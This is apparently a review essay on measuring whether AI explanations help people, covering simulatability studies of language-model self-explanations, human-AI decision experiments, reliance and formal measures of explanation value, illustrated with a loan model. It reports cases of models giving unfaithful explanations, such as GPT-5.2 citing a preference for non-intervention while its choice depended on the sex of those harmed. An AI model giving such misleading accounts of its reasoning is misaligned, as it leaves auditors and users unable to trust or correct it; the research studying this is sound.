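Suppose a language model assesses loans and explains one refusal by saying that it never approves applicants with three or more late payments. A researcher writes ten altered applications. For two of them, a reader can't tell from the explanation what the model will do, so the researcher sets them aside. If the model decides as the reader expects on six of the other eight, precision is 75%. If those eight applications differ only in postcode, generality is low. An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on the other, and Chen and colleagues found practically no correlation between the two.

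Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both since superseded. On yes-or-no questions that took several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. They consider this low because guessing would give about 50%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich was hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision was also unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations (a correlation of about 0.01), so training models to give explanations that people like may not make the models more predictable.

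Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the answers without the explanations, so precision does not show how much the explanations helped. But when they made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so readers were clearly responding to the content of the explanations.

People made the predictions for those factual questions. For a second task, about which of two replies readers would prefer, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the predictor. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but agreement was low in both cases, around 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

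Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to tasks where the model writes free text. Predictions are harder to score in these tasks, because a person may correctly predict the gist of a summary without matching its wording.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A two-point gain among so few people could easily be due to chance or practice, though Hong and Roth count it as evidence that explanations help. The gain also does little to justify the much larger rise in confidence. Participants sometimes abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation contained a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to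 the new question.

### When another model makes the predictions

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger model and 31 for the weaker one. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may have come from answering more often. On questions with two possible answers, they matched the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time. A study that uses language models as predictors may therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

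Most of the recent large studies use models in place of people to make the predictions, because models are cheap. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one predictor with explanations and another without, and uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five language models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions, and no people took part. Each of the 7,000 test items paired a case, such as a patient or an employee, with a real case that differed in at most two features.

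Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider could not have guessed.

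But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex played a part.

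Language models can have the same two problems as people when they predict a system's output. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues had fairly small language models predict the output of text classifiers. Half of the classifications in the test were correct, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets the predictors scored over 70% without explanations or examples, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations added little. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, an explanation that listed words such as "teeth" as evidence for "dentist" did no better than one that listed only words such as "professor" as evidence against it.

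An earlier version of the test, from 2025, replaced the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 0" to try to make predictors use the explanations. Poché and colleagues then added an explanation that revealed which profession each label stood for. It beat every real explanation method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend that such tests include a deliberately leaky explanation like this one, to show whether leakage raises scores, and use more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

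Results also depend on which behaviour the predictor has to anticipate. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects odd behaviour from ordinary use of language models. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code in only 1 of 30. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

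Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictor three tools that describe a model's internal activity in readable terms. None improved its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests where researchers planted a hidden behaviour for the tools to find. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely that one caused the other.

### Is prediction the right test?

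A person can predict a system well for the wrong reasons. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants made accurate predictions but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. At the bank, someone might notice that the model usually refuses people who rent their homes. If renters have more late payments on average, and the model uses only late payments, this person will predict many ordinary cases correctly. A counterfactual question about a renter who has always paid on time would expose the mistake, so counterfactual simulation is the stricter test. People can also understand a system but fail a prediction test, for example if they know how eight features work together but can't do the sum in their heads. Speith and colleagues treat prediction as only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

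Counterfactual simulation comes close to testing what the applicant needs from an explanation, as long as the test uses changes the applicant could actually make. An applicant who can predict whether paying off a car loan would bring the score up to 50 has the understanding they need, even if they can't predict the model's decisions about other people.

The loan officer should be tested on picking out the applications that the model gets wrong, rather than on forward simulation. The officer sees the score anyway and has to decide whether to trust it, and the apartment experiments show that people can become better at predicting a model without becoming better at noticing its mistakes.

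The developer doesn't need to predict an output either, because they can run the model in seconds. Karvonen and colleagues concede this about their own test. They use prediction as a sign that an explanation has identified the real cause of a behaviour, which is useful for a developer to know because nobody can run every case in advance.

An overall accuracy figure could mislead an auditor. Suppose the auditor predicts 950 of 1,000 decisions correctly, and the 50 errors are all unexpected refusals within a minority group of 100 people. The 95% score would hide the pattern the auditor was looking for, while the bank's records would show the group's refusal rate without any predictions. Prediction becomes useful to the auditor when the records don't cover the case, for example if the bank wants to start lending in a new region and the auditor has to judge whether the model will treat people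 there fairly.

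## Do people decide better when given an explanation?

A loan officer needs explanations to make better lending decisions, so the most direct test is to count how many of those decisions are right. Researchers give one group advice from an AI system with explanations, give another group the same advice without them, and compare the two. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) describes an experiment in which AI advice made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. If the researchers had compared explained advice only with no advice, the explanations would have seemed to help.

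Team performance is the quality of the decisions that a person and an AI system make together. Researchers compare it with how well the person and the AI each do alone. A team that beats both has achieved complementary performance. If the bank's officers do better with the model than without it, but worse than the model alone, the bank would make fewer mistakes by leaving the decisions to the model.

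### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on advice when they accept it even though it is wrong, and under-rely on it when they reject it even though it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both errors.

Suppose two groups of loan officers decide the same 100 applications, and the model gives the right advice on 80 of them.

| | Trusting officers | Sceptical officers |
| --- | --- | --- |
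| Right advice accepted | 78 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 2 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Both groups are 80% accurate, but the trusting officers miss nearly all of the model's mistakes and the sceptical ones throw away a fifth of its good advice. For yes-or-no decisions, the relationship is

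team accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

where a is the share of advice that is right, u is the share of right advice that people reject, and o is the share of wrong advice that they accept. If a recession made the model right on only 60 applications in 100 and the officers kept their habits, the trusting group's accuracy would fall to 62.5%, while the sceptical group's would stay at 80%.

The formula also shows that an explanation can raise accuracy without helping people judge the advice. If it makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept advice, whether the advice is right or wrong, accuracy changes by 10 × (2a − 1) points. If the model is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 6 points.

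Most experiments score reliance by outcomes, which can fault people for what they couldn't have known. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two identical loan applications on which the AI gives the same advice, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Fok and Weld instead call reliance appropriate when people follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. This is fairer to the officer, but researchers then have to estimate how well the person and the AI would each do on each type of case.

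Even perfect reliance does not guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right only 10% of the time, but two people can always tell when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves. With the AI, one person's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and the other's from 50% to 55%.

### Predicting the AI versus deciding with it

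*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ratings and prediction tests lead to the same conclusions as studies of real decisions. The study used photographs of 24 meals, and the question for each was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers with either four photos of plates it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

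In the first experiment, the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content of meals and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen of them had no AI, 19 saw its advice alone, and 65 saw its advice with explanations, which were similar photos for half of the meals and ingredient lists for the other half.

| | Similar photos | Ingredient lists |
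| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: share of people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real decisions: share of people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences and trust both reversed between the two experiments. The prediction scores did not indicate that one kind of explanation would be much better for catching the AI's mistakes. When people made real decisions, they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though the lists left them more likely to accept a wrong answer. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

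They think the difference is due to effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can skip it when deciding about a meal. Participants in the first experiment found the ingredient lists more demanding, so those in the second may have avoided the work by trusting the AI. A small follow-up supports this. Eleven people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar photos, like the people in the prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations had probably made them pay attention.

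The experiments show that results from one task may not carry over to another. They are sometimes also taken to show that prediction tests favour the wrong explanations, but a designer who followed the preferences from the prediction experiment would have chosen the photos, which were better for catching mistakes. It is unclear how much of the reversal was due to effort, because only the people making predictions knew the true fat content.

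Explanations helped overall. Without the AI, people were right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were right 68% of the time with its advice and 74% with advice and explanations, but the AI alone would have scored 75%.

### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all the earlier studies that reported explanations made human-AI teams more accurate, the AI was much better than the people and would have done better still alone. In an experiment on predicting loan defaults, for example, people with the AI's help closed only about two-thirds of the gap between their own performance and the AI's. When the AI is much better than the people, an explanation can improve decisions just by persuading them to agree with the AI.

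Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants worked without the AI, saw its answer and its confidence as a percentage, or saw both with an explanation, with about 100 people in each group. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's answer. For logic questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had adapted from a test preparation book.

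Every group with AI assistance was more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words the AI based its answer on.

The average combined two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its answer either way. Bansal and colleagues connect this with psychological research in which people tend to believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. An argument for one answer gives them little reason to be suspicious, especially if they read it before forming their own view. Few people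 seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Of the several hundred whose written comments the researchers analysed, only 17 mentioned doing so.

The confidence figure was also hard to improve on. The researchers split each set of 50 reviews into the 25 on which the AI was most confident and the 25 on which it was least confident. Seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the less confident half, so anyone who took more care when the percentage was low would have focused on the reviews with most of the mistakes.

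The researchers therefore tried a different kind of explanation. When the AI was confident, it explained only its own answer, and when it was unsure, it also gave the case for the alternative. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer themselves and catch the AI's occasional confident mistakes. Explanations written by a person did no better than automatic ones on the reviews.

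Book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy on them by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that people learned to be wary of the AI because most of its mistakes on these reviews were obvious. Explanations therefore do not always increase over-reliance, but a bank's model is unlikely to make mostly obvious mistakes.

### What happens when the experiments are pooled?

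A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. To put different measures on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. Hedges' g is this ratio with a small correction for sample size. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

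The paper suggests that people who are good at a task may also know when to overrule the AI. It cites an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. On photos of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own 73%.

Whether an experiment included explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. But the comparison was mostly between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and these differences could easily have hidden a real effect.

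*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) comes closer to answering the question. This meta-analysis of 33 studies, with 7,706 participants in total, compared people who received AI advice and explanations with people who received only the advice. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If officers average 70 correct decisions in 100, with a standard deviation of 10 across officers, that is about one more correct decision per 100.

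Even this may be an overestimate. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which could come, for example, from excluding participants after assigning them to groups. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05, and not significant, in those with a low risk. The type of explanation did not account for the differences between studies.

A small average effect can hide larger effects in both directions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Explanations can also help lay people. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) had 4,302 people classify radiology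 reports as normal or abnormal, and those who saw explanations did better.

Newer AI has not removed the gap between human-AI teams and the better partner working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to find papers and extract data for a meta-analysis of 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (effect size 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

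This time, experiments with explanations did show larger gains over people working alone. That could mean explanations from language models are more useful than highlighted words, but the analysis was exploratory and the experiments may have differed in other ways. Also, because the comparison was with people who had no AI, explanations that only persuaded people to follow good advice would produce the same result.

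Explanations may help more when people find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with complementary performance in studies that gave people this feedback, and with losses in studies that did not. Perhaps people learn from feedback which explanations to distrust. Feedback can't be enough by itself, because Bansal and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had judged a review correctly, and explanations still did not help. Feedback can also be slow to arrive, and loan officers would have to wait years for it.

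### A fluent explanation or a stated probability?

Language models can justify a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, which might make over-reliance worse. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this with science and engineering students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. To separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation, they first had 27 students solve visual puzzles by picking the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the advice and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the advice but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

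In the next experiment, 100 students in five groups each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. These puzzles have many possible answers, so people who reject a wrong answer from the AI can still choose a different wrong one. Cohen and colleagues therefore measured error recovery, the share of the AI's mistakes for which people found the correct answer.

Students who read a language model's explanation recovered from 13 of the AI's 80 mistakes (16.2%), while those who saw the AI's probability for each option recovered from 30 of 80 (37.5%). Each group had 20 students, and each student faced four mistakes. The test across all four groups with AI support narrowly missed significance (p = .055), and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly either. The comparison was also uneven, because the explanations and their answers came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the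 probabilities came from a network trained on this type of puzzle. The wrong answers shown to one group may therefore have been more tempting than those shown to the other.

A third experiment gave the opposite result. Eighty students answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Right advice accepted | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
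| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who read the language model's explanations were more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. They accepted more of its right answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones, which persuasion alone cannot explain. Their advantage in overall accuracy was significant. The evidence on recovery is less clear, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistics for recovery as for accuracy, probably by mistake.

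Probabilities did little to help these students because ChatGPT-5 often assigned high probabilities to its wrong answers. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out, so people could use them to spot possible mistakes. Bansal and colleagues' confidence figures worked well for the same reason. Before the bank shows its officers a probability, it should check whether the model's mistakes are concentrated among its least confident scores.

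The explanations may have worked better for the logic questions because students could check each step of a verbal argument against the text. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check. But the experiments also used different models, and neither tested people on decisions in their own work.

Making an explanation more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar among people who also read neutral explanations, but lower among those who read explanations designed to persuade. The analysis was exploratory, but its result fits the idea that persuasion makes people less likely to correct the AI.

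### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld argue that these results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. In their main example, an AI claims that there is a way through a maze. A person who doubts it would have to solve the maze to find out, but if the AI draws the path, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the good answers quickly and spend their time on the rest, so the person and the AI together can do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

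Most AI explanations describe how the model reached its answer but don't show that the answer is right. For example, an AI may class a film review as positive and highlight several glowing sentences, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted sentences are a plausible reason for a wrong answer. An explanation can also be obviously bad when the answer is right, and someone who rejects the answer for that reason makes a mistake. Even if they don't reject it, they have to solve the problem from scratch.

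Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, including one from a study of lending decisions, human-AI teams given explanations did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three others the teams did, but they also did so without explanations. Only the remaining five used explanations that let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the teams outperformed both.

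The close match is a little suspect because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already available. They classed the arguments in Bansal and colleagues' logic questions as not allowing it. But arguments about the same kind of question helped Cohen and colleagues' students a great deal, so either those arguments were easier to verify or something else made the difference. Unless researchers rate explanations for verifiability before an experiment, the theory can fit almost any result.

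Fok and Weld make some predictions that researchers could test. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. They expect that showing people the shortest path to all three exits will help, but that showing only the path to the AI's chosen exit will not help much, because people can't compare it with the others.

The theory also fits some of the successes. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, gave heatmaps to experts doing visual inspections. A heatmap that marks a suspected fault shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can then see whether the fault is there. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, who did better with step-by-step reasoning than with a diagnosis alone, could likewise compare each step with what they knew about the case.

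Lending is a hard case because nobody can verify today that an applicant will repay in three years. Fok and Weld make the same point about predicting whether someone will reoffend. But partial checks are still possible. An officer who learns that the score of 31 depends heavily on an income figure from two years ago can ask for a recent payslip, which could expose one kind of mistake but would not prove the refusal right or wrong. An officer who learns that late payments took off 12 points has less to check, unless the explanation also identifies the payments. How much an officer gains from a check will depend on how long it takes and whether the officer is willing to do it.

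Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness for a single decision. An explanation could misdescribe how the AI found the path through a maze and still prove that the path exists. This is persuasive for mazes, but an explanation of a credit score can rarely prove anything about repayment. If it also misstates which facts the model used, the officer may check the wrong document.

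### Users who make no decision with the model

A refused applicant receives no advice to accept or reject, so over-reliance and under-reliance don't apply to them. The bank could count how many applicants succeed when they reapply, or how many successfully challenge a mistaken refusal. But these numbers also depend on things other than the explanation, such as whether the applicant can afford to pay off a debt. An explanation that didn't make the officers more accurate might still be the only way for an applicant to discover that the bank had used the wrong income.

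The auditor does not decide individual loans either. Fok and Weld limit their argument to people who decide with an AI's advice, and they expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing. They also mention the so-called right to explanation in EU data protection law. An auditor needs to know what the model computes, so an unfaithful explanation would mislead the auditor even if it supported good decisions. The appropriate measure might be how many planted faults auditors find with and without explanations.

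Accuracy is an incomplete measure even for the loan officer. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants used the highlighted words to read reviews faster, and accuracy doesn't measure speed. The law may also require a person to take responsibility for a decision, and then the bank can't leave it to the model, even if the model is more accurate. Bansal and colleagues find it ethically troubling if explanations merely make that person more compliant.

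Outside an experiment, the bank cannot count all of its officers' mistakes. It eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, and so how often officers were wrong to accept the model's advice to lend, but it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. An explanation that led officers to accept more of the model's mistaken advice to refuse could therefore look harmless in the bank's records, and only the applicants would be harmed.

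## Can the user's knowledge and task be written into the formula?

An experiment with loan officers measures how an explanation affected the average participant, and the bank gets the result only after designing the explanation and paying for the study. Some researchers have tried to define an explanation's value to a particular user, so that the bank could estimate it in advance. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language L, for an audience A and a purpose P. The model is explainable if some such representation is accurate, the audience understands the language and the purpose is met. The definition doesn't produce a number, because somebody still has to find out whether the audience understands and whether the explanation served its purpose. Three mathematical proposals are meant to fill that gap.

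### How much uncertainty does an explanation remove?

Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, start from the idea that a prediction can surprise the user and that an explanation makes it less surprising. Let x stand for the features of a case, such as one loan application, and ŷ for the model's prediction. Let u stand for what the user already makes of the case. This might be a feature the user has noticed, or the answer from a simple rule of thumb. Let e be the explanation, which also depends on x. Its score is

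I(e; ŷ | u) = H(ŷ | u) − H(ŷ | u, e)

H(ŷ | u) is the entropy of the prediction ŷ given u, a standard measure of a person's uncertainty about ŷ when they know u. H(ŷ | u, e) is the uncertainty that remains once that person also has the explanation e. The difference, I, is the conditional mutual information, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

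Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, had already used mutual information to pick the features that reveal most about a model's output in each case. Jung and Nardelli later added the user, u. Without u, the 2018 score would give two users looking at the same application the same features.

The formula becomes simple when the features follow a normal distribution and the prediction is a weighted sum. Entropy then depends only on the variance, and

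I(e; ŷ | u) = ½ log₂ (variance of ŷ given u ÷ variance of ŷ given u and e)

Suppose the bank's score is

ŷ = 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃

where x₁ is the payment record, x₂ is income and x₃ is years in the current job. The three are independent, and the bank has rescaled each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each feature contributes the square of its weight to the variance of the score, so the total is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. A loan officer who already knows the payment record still faces a variance of 5. Showing this officer the income leaves a variance of 1, which is worth ½ log₂(5/1), or 1.16 bits. Showing the payment record again is worth nothing. For an officer who knows only the income, the payment record cuts the variance from 10 to 1, which is worth ½ log₂(10/1), or 1.66 bits.

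| What the officer already knows | Variance left | Value of showing payment record | Value of showing income | Value of showing years in job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 14 | 0.74 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Payment record | 5 | 0 | 1.16 bits | 0.16 bits |
| Income | 10 | 1.66 bits | 0 | 0.08 bits |

The formula accounts for what an officer already knows, whereas an ordinary ranking by importance would put the payment record first for everybody, including the officer who has just read it. The formula also shows that the user who knows least does not always get the most from an explanation. The payment record gives more information to the officer who knows the income than to the one who knows nothing. It removes 9 units of variance in both cases, but bits depend on the proportion removed, and 9 out of 10 is a larger proportion than 9 out of 14.

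To apply the method to a real officer, the bank could ask the officer to estimate the model's scores for, say, 200 past applications. A program would then search for the few features that best reproduce the model's scores when combined with those estimates in a weighted sum. Those features become the explanation because they supply information the officer's estimates miss.

### What the bits leave out

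Repeating a score removes all uncertainty about it, so "Your score is 31" would beat every real explanation. Jung and Nardelli therefore restrict which explanations are allowed. In their example, an explanation can consist only of a small number of features. Somebody has to choose that limit, just as somebody has to set the complexity term in LIME. The number of bits also doesn't depend on whether the user understands a feature. A ratio of debts to credit limits could provide many bits even if the applicant had never heard of it.

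The bank would also have to know u, and the formula assumes that the user draws the best possible conclusions from it. An officer's estimates could be exactly backwards, so that the applicants they rate highest get the model's lowest scores. Those estimates would still determine the model's score perfectly, so under the formula the officer would have nothing to learn, even though a real person in that position would badly need an explanation.

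The formula fits applicants poorly for a different reason. It measures which facts about the case a person is missing, and treats the weights as known. Applicants usually know their own payment record, income and years in the job, so in the example above the formula gives them no uncertainty about the score, even though they may have no idea how the bank weighs these facts. One could treat the weights as uncertain too, but would then have to describe what each applicant believes about them.

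Conditional mutual information also cannot be negative, so the lowest score an explanation can get is zero. The formula therefore cannot represent an explanation that misleads people, as some did in the experiments on decisions.

Jung and Nardelli tested the method by predicting the brightness of a pixel in an aerial photograph of Helsinki from the pixels near it. They did not try it on users. For u, they assumed that someone with experience of image processing would summarize the nearby pixels by their average brightness.

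In later work, Jung and others applied the same idea to the model instead of the explanation. Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, score how explainable a model h is to a user as

E(h | u) = C − H(h | u)

where H(h | u) is the uncertainty about the model's predictions given the user's signal u, and C is a constant that keeps the score from being negative. Empirical risk minimisation is the usual way to train a model, by choosing the one with the smallest average error on past cases. Zhang and colleagues add λH(h | u) to that error, where the number λ sets how much accuracy they are willing to give up. For a weighted sum, this amounts to penalising scores that stray from a rescaled version of the user's own view. The penalty can improve the model if the user knows the subject well, and make it worse if not. By itself, the explainability score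 would favour a bank that gave every applicant the same score, since nobody would ever be uncertain about it. Only the error term prevents this.

Again, no users took part. In one test, the model predicted a day's maximum temperature in Finland from its minimum, and the "user's" signal was the true maximum with some noise added. In the other, a decision tree was used to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The signal was whether a tweet contained any of the five most frequent words in tweets that raters had judged inappropriate. The tree classified 92.9% of new tweets correctly, but Zhang and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary tree for comparison. They also controlled the uncertainty indirectly, by limiting the number of yes-or-no questions in the tree, since each question can add at most one bit. This limit caps the tree's complexity and would be the same for every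 user.

### Understanding as closeness to the right answer

Predicting the score is only one of the things a user might want to do. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things a person can understand, each of which they write as a function of the case x:

- f(x) is the true answer, such as whether the applicant would repay.
- g(x) is the model's answer, such as "lend" or "refuse".
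- z(x) is the model's error, which is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree.

The person has their own version of each, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ. Understanding is how close the person's version is to the real one, and researchers can estimate it by asking the person for answers and counting how many match. Chen and colleagues looked at 32 studies of explanations and found that every quantitative measure of people's behaviour fitted one of the three. For example, a prediction test compares gᴴ with g, and a decision test compares fᴴ with f.

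Their account of what each group needs is close to the situation at the bank. Loan officers mainly need to understand f. Loan applicants may care more about g and especially z, because they want to know whether they can appeal. Developers want to find the model's errors and eventually change g. Auditors want to know whether g and z comply with the law.

Chen and colleagues then ask which kinds of understanding an explanation can improve. They write H for the person's intuitions about the subject, such as the belief that people with late payments are more likely to default. (H does not stand for entropy here.) They prove two theorems about explanations that come from the model alone, such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations.

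**Theorem 1.** If the person cannot see the model's prediction, an explanation derived from g can improve their understanding of g.

**Theorem 2.** If the person can see the prediction, an explanation derived only from g cannot further improve their understanding of f or z unless one makes assumptions about H.

The first theorem holds because the explanation gives the person information about the model that they would not otherwise have. To see why the second holds, suppose a loan officer knows nothing about lending. The explanation comes from the model, and the model's prediction is already its best estimate of whether the applicant will repay. The officer can therefore do no better than copy the prediction, with or without the explanation. If the person already knows the right answer, the theorem is trivial, because they can tell whether the prediction is wrong just by seeing it. Therefore,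 on tasks where the person doesn't know the answers, a person and an AI together cannot outperform the better of the two working alone unless the person's intuitions contribute something.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who sorts news articles by topic but understands no human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model has classed as sport. The alien can learn from this that the model associates that string of symbols with the sports category, but not what sport is or whether the model has made a mistake.

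People who do know something about the subject can use an explanation to check whether the model relied on relevant information and whether that information moved the prediction in a sensible direction. An officer who reads that a high income lowered a score has reason to be suspicious. An explanation can also teach people something new. In a dataset of fake hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was an unexpected sign of a fake, because paid writers had invented reviews of Chicago hotels and people who make up a story tend to leave out specific details such as street names. A reader who works this out can apply it to other reviews.

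Theorem 2 assumes that the prediction contains everything useful the model can offer. This is doubtful if the officer sees only "lend" or "refuse". The model may have put the chance of repayment at 51% for one applicant and 99% for another, and both would appear as "lend". Even an officer who knew nothing about lending could use those percentages to pick out the riskier loans, if they were reliable. The theorem still holds if the percentage counts as part of the prediction, but then it is about what explanations add to a well-calibrated probability, which many systems don't display. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend putting information about errors into explanations, for example by stating how often the model is right when it relies on the word "Chicago".

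### An experiment that hides the meaning of the features

Chen and colleagues took away some people's intuitions by hiding what the features meant. They asked 242 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Of these, 136 saw each person's age and education, while the other 106 saw the same information as numbers labelled "feature A" and "feature B". Everyone also saw an invented model's prediction and which of the two features had influenced it more.

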